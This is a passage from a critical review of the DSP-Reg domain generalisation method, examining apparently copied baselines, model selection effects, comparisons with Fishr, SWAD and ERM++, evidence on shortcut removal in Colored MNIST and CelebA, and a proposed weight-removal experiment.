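Han and colleagues probably copied most of the other baselines too. For 16 methods, their accuracies are identical to those in the GGA paper. The errors in their ERM row (±0.9, 0.9, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.6) are the AND-mask's errors from the GGA paper, and the row cites *SAND-mask* as the source for ERM. It looks as if someone copied the AND-mask row and changed only the name and the accuracies. ERM's error on Terra Incognita is listed as ±0.3, whereas Ramé and colleagues give ±1.8.

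Ballas and Diou say they copied baseline results from other papers, which is common because rerunning baselines takes so much computation. Such comparisons mix the effect of a method with the effect of the set-up. Published ERM results differ by 1.3 points on PACS and about 3 on DomainNet, which is more than DSP-Reg's margin over GGA on either dataset.

The PACS ablation without the penalty should avoid this problem, because it is ERM run with DSP-Reg's own code. But its average of 85.5% exactly matches the published figure, so this row may also be copied.

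### Fishr and the gradient masks

Fishr is missing from the main table, although Han and colleagues discuss it as a close relative of DSP-Reg. This may be because it is also missing from the GGA paper's table. Ramé and colleagues tested Fishr in 2022 with two ways of choosing hyperparameters, and listed results for the AND-mask and SAND-mask from the SAND-mask paper. Their averages include Colored MNIST and rotated digits, so the averages below cover only the five photo datasets.

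| Settings chosen on | Method | PACS | VLCS | Office-Home | Terra Incognita | DomainNet | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training domains | ERM | 85.5% | 77.5% | 66.5% | 46.1% | 40.9% | 63.3% |
| Training domains | Fishr | 85.5% | 77.8% | 67.8% | 47.4% | 41.7% | 64.0% |
| Training domains | AND-mask | 84.4% | 78.1% | 65.6% | 44.6% | 37.2% | 62.0% |
| Training domains | SAND-mask | 84.6% | 77.4% | 65.8% | 42.9% | 32.1% | 60.6% |
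| Test domain | ERM | 86.7% | 77.6% | 66.4% | 53.0% | 41.3% | 65.0% |
| Test domain | Fishr | 86.9% | 78.2% | 68.2% | 53.6% | 41.8% | 65.7% |
| Test domain | AND-mask | 86.4% | 76.4% | 66.1% | 49.8% | 37.9% | 63.3% |
| Test domain | SAND-mask | 85.9% | 76.2% | 65.9% | 50.2% | 32.2% | 62.1% |

Fishr beats ERM by about 0.7 points on average with either kind of selection. Both masks do worse than ERM on average, mostly because of DomainNet. One possible reason is that training on DomainNet uses five domains at once, so the signs of their gradients are less likely to agree.

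With training-domain selection, Fishr is 2.6 points behind DSP-Reg's reported average, so DSP-Reg would still be at the top of the table if Fishr were included. CORAL, a simpler method that matches feature covariances between domains, averages about 64.5%, slightly ahead of Fishr.

In a more recent comparison, *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) lists PACS accuracies of 85.5% for Fishr and 83.8% for ERM, a gap of 1.7 points. Fishr and ERM both score 85.5% in Ramé and colleagues' training-domain results, so the gap comes entirely from the lower ERM figure in the newer paper.

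### Choosing hyperparameters on the test domain

Switching to test-domain selection raises ERM's accuracy on Terra Incognita from 46.1% to 53.0%, with no change to the training method. This 6.9-point gain is larger than DSP-Reg's 4.6-point lead over ERM on the same dataset.

Model selection matters because models that do equally well on the training domains can differ in accuracy on a new one. Suppose the test accuracies of 20 models have a standard deviation of 3 points and are unrelated to their training-domain accuracies. Choosing the model with the highest test accuracy then gives, on average, about 5.6 points more test accuracy than choosing by training-domain accuracy.

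Test-domain scores therefore aren't comparable with DSP-Reg's. For the photo datasets, the fair comparison with DSP-Reg's 66.7% is Fishr's 64.0%. Fishr's headline average of 70.8% comes from test-domain selection and includes the rotated digits, on which every method gets about 98%.

Ramé and colleagues nevertheless prefer test-domain selection, partly because training-domain selection can favour shortcuts. In the two-feature example, the ERM solution performs better than a model using only shape on validation data from A and B, so an experimenter would choose the ERM model, which follows colour. Training-domain selection could therefore reject the right model even after an invariance method had found it.

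They also argue that users would label a few examples from a new domain before relying on a model there. This is reasonable, and DomainBed limits the advantage by allowing only one check per hyperparameter setting. But someone with labelled examples from the new domain could also train on some of them, which would no longer be domain generalisation.

### A comparison with small vision transformers

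*Moment Alignment* (2025) compared ERM, Fishr and its own method, CMA, using a small vision transformer on three photo datasets (PACS, VLCS and Terra Incognita) and two digit datasets. Its main results use test-domain selection, so they aren't comparable with DSP-Reg's either.

| Selection and datasets | ERM | Fishr | CMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test domain, all five datasets | 69.2% | 71.2% | 71.5% |
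| Test domain, photo datasets only | 64.5% | 65.4% | 65.8% |
| Training domains, all five datasets | 68.1% | 68.6% | 68.3% |
| Training domains, photo datasets only | 63.7% | 64.3% | 64.1% |

CMA's advantage over ERM falls from 2.3 points to 0.4 when one leaves out the digit datasets and selects models on the training domains. Much of the 2.3-point advantage comes from Colored MNIST.

A single domain can also strongly affect these averages. On one Terra Incognita location, CMA scored 44.7% with test-domain selection and ERM scored 25.0%. On another, CMA was about 7 points worse than ERM. With training-domain selection, CMA's accuracy at the first location was 19.0%.

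The experiments used five hyperparameter settings per method instead of DomainBed's usual 20, which makes the selected models depend more on luck. *Moment Alignment* presents the experiments as a proof of concept and doesn't claim that CMA is better than existing methods.

### Weight averaging and a better-tuned ERM

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found in 2020 that well-tuned ERM matched or beat the prominent domain generalisation methods of the time. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) still cites this result as the reason for its own benchmark. ERM has since improved, mainly through weight averaging, which combines the parameters from many points in a training run into one network. Averaging tends to produce flatter solutions and keeps the network closer to its pretrained weights.

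These are average accuracies on the five photo datasets with a ResNet-50. All of them except DSP-Reg's come from *ERM++*:

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| ERM | 64.2% |
| DSP-Reg | 66.7% |
| ERM with SWAD (weight averaging within a run) | 66.9% |
| CORAL with SWAD | 67.3% |
| ERM with DiWA (weight averaging across several runs) | 68.0% |
| ERM++ | 68.9% |

SWAD, a weight-averaging method from 2021, doesn't compare domains, yet it is about as accurate as DSP-Reg. It is ahead on PACS, Office-Home and DomainNet, and behind on VLCS and Terra Incognita. Han and colleagues don't compare DSP-Reg with any weight-averaging methods, so DSP-Reg leads only among the methods in their table.

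The two approaches might work well together. Adding CORAL to SWAD raised average accuracy by 0.4 points, so matching domains can still help a little when weights are averaged. Han and colleagues suggest combining DSP-Reg with other kinds of methods, but they report no experiments that do so.

ERM++ keeps the ordinary ERM loss and changes the rest of the training procedure:

- It trains until accuracy on the validation images stops improving, then retrains on all the data, including those images.
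- It trains the new final layer alone for a few hundred steps, so that large early gradients don't damage the pretrained features.
- It averages the parameters over the whole run.
- It starts from a ResNet-50 pretrained with stronger image distortions.

ERM++ scores 2.2 points higher than DSP-Reg, but the two aren't directly comparable because they start from different weights. The result still shows that improving ordinary training can raise accuracy as much as adding a new penalty. Teterwak and colleagues found that adding other methods to ERM++ raised average accuracy by only about 0.5 points, whereas adding some of the same methods to ordinary ERM raised it by around 4.

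### Large pretrained models

Pretraining has a larger effect than any of these changes. In the results Ballas and Diou listed for SAGE, ERM averaged 75.5% with CLIP, about 11 points more than with a ResNet-50. But a larger network doesn't guarantee such a gain. *ERM++* lists only 61.1% for ordinary ERM with ViT-B, a larger vision transformer, and 73.7% when a method called MIRO keeps its features close to the pretrained ones. ERM++ itself reached 78.6% with a ViT-B that started from DINOv2 weights.

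Such scores may partly measure what a model learned before fine-tuning. Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, tested this with CLIP-type models, which turn images and text into vectors. Before fine-tuning, they measured the cosine similarity between each test image's vector and the vector for its correct label. They then fine-tuned the models on the training domains and compared accuracy at different levels of similarity.

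Accuracy was nearly perfect for images with high initial similarity and close to zero for some with low similarity. Whether the pretraining data contained a similar-looking image, by contrast, predicted accuracy only weakly. When the team split the five photo datasets by initial similarity, every method did poorly on the images that the pretrained model had not already matched to their labels. Newer methods did no better on these images than a combination of older ones.

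*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) tested whether CLIP generalises to new domains or whether its pretraining data already covered most of them. CLIP models trained only on natural images, or only on renditions such as drawings, generalised to other domains about as poorly as models trained on ImageNet. Much of CLIP's advantage therefore comes from the variety of its pretraining data.

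According to the survey *Generalizing vision-language models to novel domains* (2025), even the better methods for fine-tuning large vision-language models reach only about 60% accuracy on the hardest shifts. An invariance penalty might help, but Han and colleagues tested DSP-Reg only with a ResNet-50.

### Replication

No other group appears to have replicated DSP-Reg in print, and the lack of public code makes replication harder. A useful replication would run ERM, SWAD, Fishr and DSP-Reg from the same pretrained weights, with the same number of hyperparameter trials, and use the training domains for model selection. It should include Terra Incognita or DomainNet in the ablations and use more than three seeds, since many of the accuracy differences are smaller than one point.

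## Evidence that shortcuts are removed

Accuracy on the photo datasets can't show whether a method removes shortcuts, because their shortcuts are mostly unknown. Data with a known shortcut, such as Colored MNIST, provide better evidence. Even then, "removing a shortcut" can mean several things, and each needs its own measurement:

| Claim | Measurement that would support it |
|---|---|
| The model relies less on the shortcut | Change the shortcut in the test images and see whether accuracy changes |
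| The network no longer represents the shortcut | Freeze the network's features and try to predict the shortcut from them |
| Particular parameters carried the shortcut | Remove those parameters and compare the effect with removing others |

A model can stop relying on a shortcut and still represent it. Suppose that in the two-feature example, a hidden layer passes on shape and colour unchanged, and the final layer gives shape a weight of 1.10 and colour a weight of 0. The predictions don't depend on colour, but a new classifier could predict colour from the hidden layer with 100% accuracy. Retraining the final layer on domains A and B would restore the ERM solution, which has 10% accuracy in the test domain.

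### Reliance on colour in Colored MNIST

Ramé and colleagues trained a small network on the original Colored MNIST. Hemati and colleagues added results for their two Hessian methods, using the same set-up. All figures are averages over ten runs, and the "grey test" column gives results for test digits without colour.

| Method | Training | Test | Grey test | Training minus test (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
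| ERM | 86.4% | 14.0% | 71.0% | 72.4 |
| IRM | 71.0% | 65.6% | 66.1% | 5.4 |
| V-REx | 71.7% | 67.2% | 68.6% | 4.5 |
| Fishr, all weights | 69.6% | 71.2% | 70.2% | −1.6 |
| Fishr, classifier only | 71.0% | 69.5% | 70.2% | 1.5 |
| Fishr, feature extractor only | 65.6% | 73.8% | 70.0% | −8.2 |
| HGP | 71.0% | 69.4% | – | 1.6 |
| Hutchinson | 61.7% | 74.0% | – | −12.3 |

Fishr raises test accuracy from 14.0% to 71.2%, close to the 75% limit for a model that uses only shape. But ERM does slightly better than Fishr on grey digits, so the ERM network had learned shape about as well. Fishr reduced the network's reliance on colour. The ERM solution of the two-feature example also predicts from shape when the input is grey. If grey is represented by a colour value of 0, the score is 1.10·x1 and the model's accuracy is 75%.

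The gap between training and test accuracy roughly measures how much a model relies on colour. Shape is equally reliable in training and test, so a model that ignores colour should have a gap near zero. A model that always follows colour gets 85% in training and 10% in the test, a gap of 75 points. Dividing each method's gap by 75 suggests that ERM's predictions follow colour on about 97% of images and IRM's on about 7%.

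A negative gap means the model partly follows the opposite of colour. By the same calculation, the Hutchinson method does this on about 16% of images, and Fishr on about 11% when its penalty covers only the feature extractor. This raises test accuracy, because the opposite of colour is right 90% of the time in the test domain. Overcorrection therefore seems to account for part of Hutchinson's 74.0% test accuracy, which Hemati and colleagues describe as near-optimal. It also lowered accuracy on the training domains to 61.7%. The result for Fishr with the penalty on all weights is better evidence of a model that ignores colour, even though its test accuracy is lower.

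The classifier's gradients depend on the features, so a penalty on the classifier also changes the feature extractor. Comparing penalties on the two parts therefore doesn't show which part contains the shortcut. The comparison only varies which weights' gradient variances the penalty uses.

### The late jump in the penalty

All the invariance methods in the table used settings that a grid search had found for IRM. The penalty's multiplier is low for the first 190 of 501 training steps and then jumps to about 91,000. The network therefore trains at first almost as it would with ERM, and the penalty later changes how it uses what it has learned.

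After the jump, Fishr's training accuracy falls and its test accuracy rises. As its theory predicts, the two training domains also end up with similar losses and curvatures. The squared difference between their losses was 0.01 with ERM and 0.000004 with Fishr. Hemati and colleagues likewise saw test accuracy rise as the Hessians became more alike, but their gradient-matching term grew stronger at the same step, so the improvement may not be due to the Hessians.

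Fishr beat IRM with settings tuned for IRM, which counts in its favour. But the penalty schedule came from experiments on Colored MNIST, where the shortcut is known. Someone whose data contained an unknown shortcut would have no such experiments to guide the size or timing of the penalty.

The results also depend on balanced classes. Hemati and colleagues made a version in which 95% of each domain's images come from one class, and kept the same settings. Test accuracy fell to 47.7% for the Hutchinson method, 35.5% for Fishr and 14.3% for IRM, compared with 16.7% for ERM. All four are below the 50% expected from guessing. Different settings might have helped, but success on the standard version doesn't automatically carry over to a small variation.

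### Colored MNIST in DomainBed

On DomainBed's version, Ramé and colleagues report these average accuracies with test-domain selection:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| ERM | 57.8% |
| AND-mask | 58.6% |
| Fish | 61.8% |
| SAND-mask | 62.3% |
| V-REx | 67.0% |
| IRM | 67.7% |
| Fishr | 68.8% |

These averages hide most of the differences, because only one of the three test domains is hard. When the domain with 10% agreement between colour and label is held out, the two agree in 60% of the pooled training data, so shape predicts the label better. When the 30% domain is held out, they agree in 50% and colour is useless. Colour is more informative than shape only when the 90% domain is held out, because predicting the opposite of what colour indicates is then right for 80% of the training data.

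Suppose every method reaches 73% accuracy on the two easier domains, as Arjovsky and colleagues' greyscale network did on the original version. Given the reported averages, accuracy on the hard domain would then be about 27% for ERM, 30% for the AND-mask and 60% for Fishr. The AND-mask's small gain makes sense because colour correlates with the label in the same direction in both remaining training domains.

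Fishr's advantage also depends on how models are selected. *Moment Alignment* reports accuracies of 54.5% for ERM, 62.0% for Fishr and 62.5% for CMA with test-domain selection. With training-domain selection, all three scored only about 51% to 52%, judging by the paper's overall averages and assuming that accuracy on the rotated digits stayed near 98%. As in the two-feature example, training-domain selection favours models that follow colour. Fishr can reduce reliance on colour, but it is hard to tell which settings achieved this without labels from the test domain.

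### Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI

Some photograph and text datasets also have known shortcuts. In Waterbirds, land birds and water birds mostly appear on matching backgrounds. In CelebA, the task is to recognise blond hair, and few blond people in the dataset are men, so gender is a shortcut. In MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another, and words such as "never" often accompany contradictions. The usual score is worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy for any combination of label and shortcut, such as blond men.

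*Moment Alignment* compared four methods on these datasets, with five runs each:

| Method | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, worst group | MultiNLI, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 84.6 ± 0.2% | 72.2 ± 0.4% | 68.8 ± 0.6% |
| CORAL | 84.9 ± 0.2% | 73.0 ± 0.2% | 68.7 ± 0.5% |
| Fishr | 86.1 ± 0.1% | 69.6 ± 1.2% | 71.6 ± 1.2% |
| CMA | 86.2 ± 0.3% | 74.2 ± 0.1% | 69.7 ± 0.7% |

CMA beats ERM by 1 to 2 points on each dataset. Fishr beats ERM by 1.5 points on Waterbirds and 2.7 on MultiNLI, but falls 2.6 points below it on CelebA. Fishr's average accuracy on CelebA also drops, from 78.8% to 74.0%, so it didn't trade accuracy on common groups for accuracy on rare ones.

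In these experiments, the features came from networks that were already trained. An algorithm called Invariant-feature Subspace Recovery then transformed the features so that a single classifier could be optimal in every domain, and the four methods trained only a linear classifier on the result. The small differences therefore show only what each penalty adds after another algorithm has dealt with much of the shortcut. The experiments didn't test whether CMA or Fishr would remove the shortcut from a network's features.

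*Moment Alignment* also tracked how much the features' means and second moments differed between domains while networks trained on VLCS. The differences remained large with ERM, narrowed with Fishr and narrowed further with CMA. But CMA was no more accurate than Fishr on VLCS (77.4% and 77.5%), and VLCS has no labelled shortcut that could be used to check what the features had lost. Features can also be similar across domains and still contain a shortcut. In the two-feature example, colour has the same mean and variance in A and B, so this comparison would show no difference even if the network represented colour perfectly. Shrinking every feature would also narrow the differences, and the consistency score for language models has the same weakness.

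### Retraining only the last layer

A network that has learned the right features but gives them too little weight can be fixed without an invariance penalty. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) proposes training with ERM, freezing everything except the last layer, and retraining that layer on a small dataset in which the shortcut doesn't hold. On Waterbirds, this greatly improved worst-group accuracy. The ERM networks had learned to recognise the birds almost as well as networks trained without the background shortcut. In a synthetic dataset, a new classifier could recover the useful features even from networks with 0% worst-group accuracy.

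In Tsoy and Konstantinov's main fine-tuning experiments, networks in which only the last layer had trained on clean images avoided 67% to 88% of the damage from the shortcut, depending on the dataset and the type of network.

The same explanation fits group distributionally robust optimisation (GroupDRO), a popular method that uses labels for the shortcut to train the network to do well on its worst group. According to *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022), most of GroupDRO's advantage over ERM comes from better weights in the last layer. After the last layer was retrained, features from ERM and GroupDRO performed about equally well.

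Retraining the last layer has limits, though. *Freeze then Train* (2022) argues that ERM learns the useful features well only if they predict the label with much less noise than the shortcut does. Otherwise, ERM's features can be worse than those of the pretrained network it started from. This condition doesn't seem to apply everywhere, since the ERM network reached 71.0% on grey digits even though colour is less noisy than shape in Colored MNIST. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023, *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*) found on medical data that a retrained model can do better on its worst group but remains susceptible to shortcuts.

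Last-layer retraining also needs data without the shortcut, whereas IRM and Fishr need only several training domains. It is still a useful comparison, because if retraining the last layer of an ERM network works as well as an invariance penalty, the penalty has probably changed how the network uses its features rather than which features it has.

### Whether the features still contain the shortcut

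In *BiasFlow*, Deng, Lin and Yang (2026) tested this directly on CelebA. They trained a ResNet-18 to recognise blond hair, froze its features, and trained two new classifiers on them. One learned to recognise blond hair from the original training data, in which blond men are rare. The other learned to predict gender. They also tried a penalty that pulls together the average features of men and women with the same hair label.

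| Training method | Worst group, original classifier | Worst group, new classifier | Accuracy in predicting gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 43.9% | 40.0% | 93.2% |
| GroupDRO | 86.3% | 40.7% | 92.5% |
| GroupDRO with added penalty | 88.0% | 64.1% | 72.2% |

GroupDRO nearly doubles worst-group accuracy, but gender remains almost as easy to predict from its features as from ERM's. A new classifier trained on the biased data is no better with GroupDRO's features than with ERM's. GroupDRO's original classifier may still not rely on gender, because the features can contain information that doesn't affect the predictions, as in the two-feature network with a colour weight of zero.

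Tsoy and Konstantinov got a different result with features learned without the shortcut. They trained the earlier layers of a ResNet-18 on balanced CelebA images and only the last layer on biased ones, and the last layer caused just 6% of the usual damage. The two experiments used different training procedures, but they suggest that GroupDRO's features are closer to ERM's than to features learned from balanced data.

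The added penalty removes some of the information about gender. With the penalty, accuracy in predicting gender is 72.2%. The reduction is larger than it looks, because always guessing "woman" on CelebA would be right around 60% of the time. The penalty also removes information that might be useful for other tasks. Accuracy in predicting whether someone wears lipstick, which is strongly correlated with gender, fell from 88.4% to 67.8%, while accuracy for narrow eyes barely changed.

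This reduction didn't protect the network against further training. After another 30 epochs of ERM on the biased data, worst-group accuracy fell to 42.6% for GroupDRO and 44.4% with the added penalty. A model used only for predictions just needs to avoid relying on the shortcut, but there is more reason to remove the shortcut information if the model will be fine-tuned.

Deng and colleagues didn't test IRM, Fishr or DSP-Reg. GroupDRO's results and the ERM network's good accuracy on grey digits both suggest that colour might still be readable from Fishr's features, but one would need to train a new classifier on them to find out.

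### DSP-Reg's heat map

There is much less evidence for DSP-Reg than for Fishr. Han and colleagues tested it only on the five photo datasets and report no experiment with a known shortcut. Their most direct evidence about parameters is a pair of heat maps showing the fall in c_k across 2,500 weights of one layer. They conclude from these maps that the method "effectively identifies and suppresses domain-sensitive parameters".

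There is no matching heat map for ERM, so the fall may not be due to the penalty. Shrinking gradients can also lower c_k through the constant ε. For example, suppose ε is 10⁻⁸ and a weight's sensitivities in two domains are 0.0003 and 0.0001, giving c = 0.5. If training makes the typical gradient 1,000 times smaller in both domains, the sensitivities become 3·10⁻¹⁰ and 10⁻¹⁰. The weight is still three times as sensitive in one domain as in the other, but its c has fallen to about 0.01.

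An ERM heat map with a negligible ε would rule out this explanation but wouldn't show which weights carried a shortcut. In the two-feature example, moving from the ERM solution to shape alone lowers the loss version of c equally for both weights, so the decrease doesn't identify the colour weight.

### Removing individual channels

Removing parameters gives stronger evidence about them. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (You, Dai and colleagues, 2025) ranked the channels of a ResNet-50 trained on Waterbirds by the size of their gradients or weights, set the top one, two or three to zero, and measured the change in training accuracy for each combination of bird and background. Accuracy changed by up to 12.0 points for birds on unusual backgrounds and by at most 2.2 points for birds on their usual backgrounds.

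This shows that a few channels can matter much more for some groups than for others, but these channels don't seem to carry the shortcut. If they detected backgrounds, removing them should help the network with birds on unusual backgrounds. But training accuracy on these birds nearly always fell, while test accuracy stayed fairly stable. You et al. conclude that the channels memorised unusual training images. However, the network was already unsure about these birds, with training accuracies of only 48% and 70%, so damage to almost any important channel might have affected them more.

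### An experiment for the parameter-level claim

A similar experiment could test whether c_k finds the weights that carry a shortcut, and Tsoy and Konstantinov's setup is a good starting point. They blended a small handwritten digit into the corner of each CIFAR-10 image as a watermark, and matched the digit to the image's class in nearly all the training images. With a strong watermark, this raised a ResNet-18's error on clean test data from 4.3% to 25.3%. The clean data also contain digits, but they are random, so the only difference is whether the digit predicts the class.

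The experiment could work as follows:

1. Create two training domains. In one version of the experiment, the digit matches the class in 95% of the images in domain A and 80% of those in domain B. In another version, matching digits appear only in A and there are no digits in B.
2. Train one network with ERM on each version, and a control network on images with random digits.
3. Compute c_k for every weight from per-example gradients, with a negligible ε.
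4. Set the top 0.1% of weights to zero, then the top 1% and the top 5%, and measure accuracy each time without retraining.
5. Do the same with weights chosen at random, by gradient size, by weight size and by average sensitivity m_k. Take the same number of weights from each layer as the c_k ranking does, so that the comparison doesn't depend on which layers lose the most.

Each test should use two sets of images, one with misleading digits and one with no digits. If the weights selected using c_k carry the shortcut, removing them should raise accuracy on the images with misleading digits and barely change it on the images without digits. If accuracy falls on both sets, the network needs those weights for ordinary recognition. Removing weights from the control network would show how much of any improvement comes from the removal itself.

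The comparison with m_k is especially important because m_k uses the same gradients but ignores differences between domains. If m_k works as well as c_k, comparing the domains adds nothing. Gradient size and weight size are also necessary controls, since You et al. found that the two rankings overlap and that both identify channels with large effects.

The index should do better when digits appear only in domain A, because it responds mainly to diversity shift. When the digits appear in both domains and only their reliability differs, it may do no better than chance, as in the two-feature example, where colour and shape have equal indices. Removing colour in that example would raise test accuracy from 10% to 75%, while removing shape would leave it at 10%.

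The same experiment could also test the penalty if it included a second network trained with DSP-Reg and a third trained with the c_k values shuffled among the weights. All three networks would then classify images with misleading digits. If DSP-Reg works as Han and colleagues describe, its network should make fewer mistakes than the other two, and removing its top-ranked weights should make less difference than it does in the ERM network.
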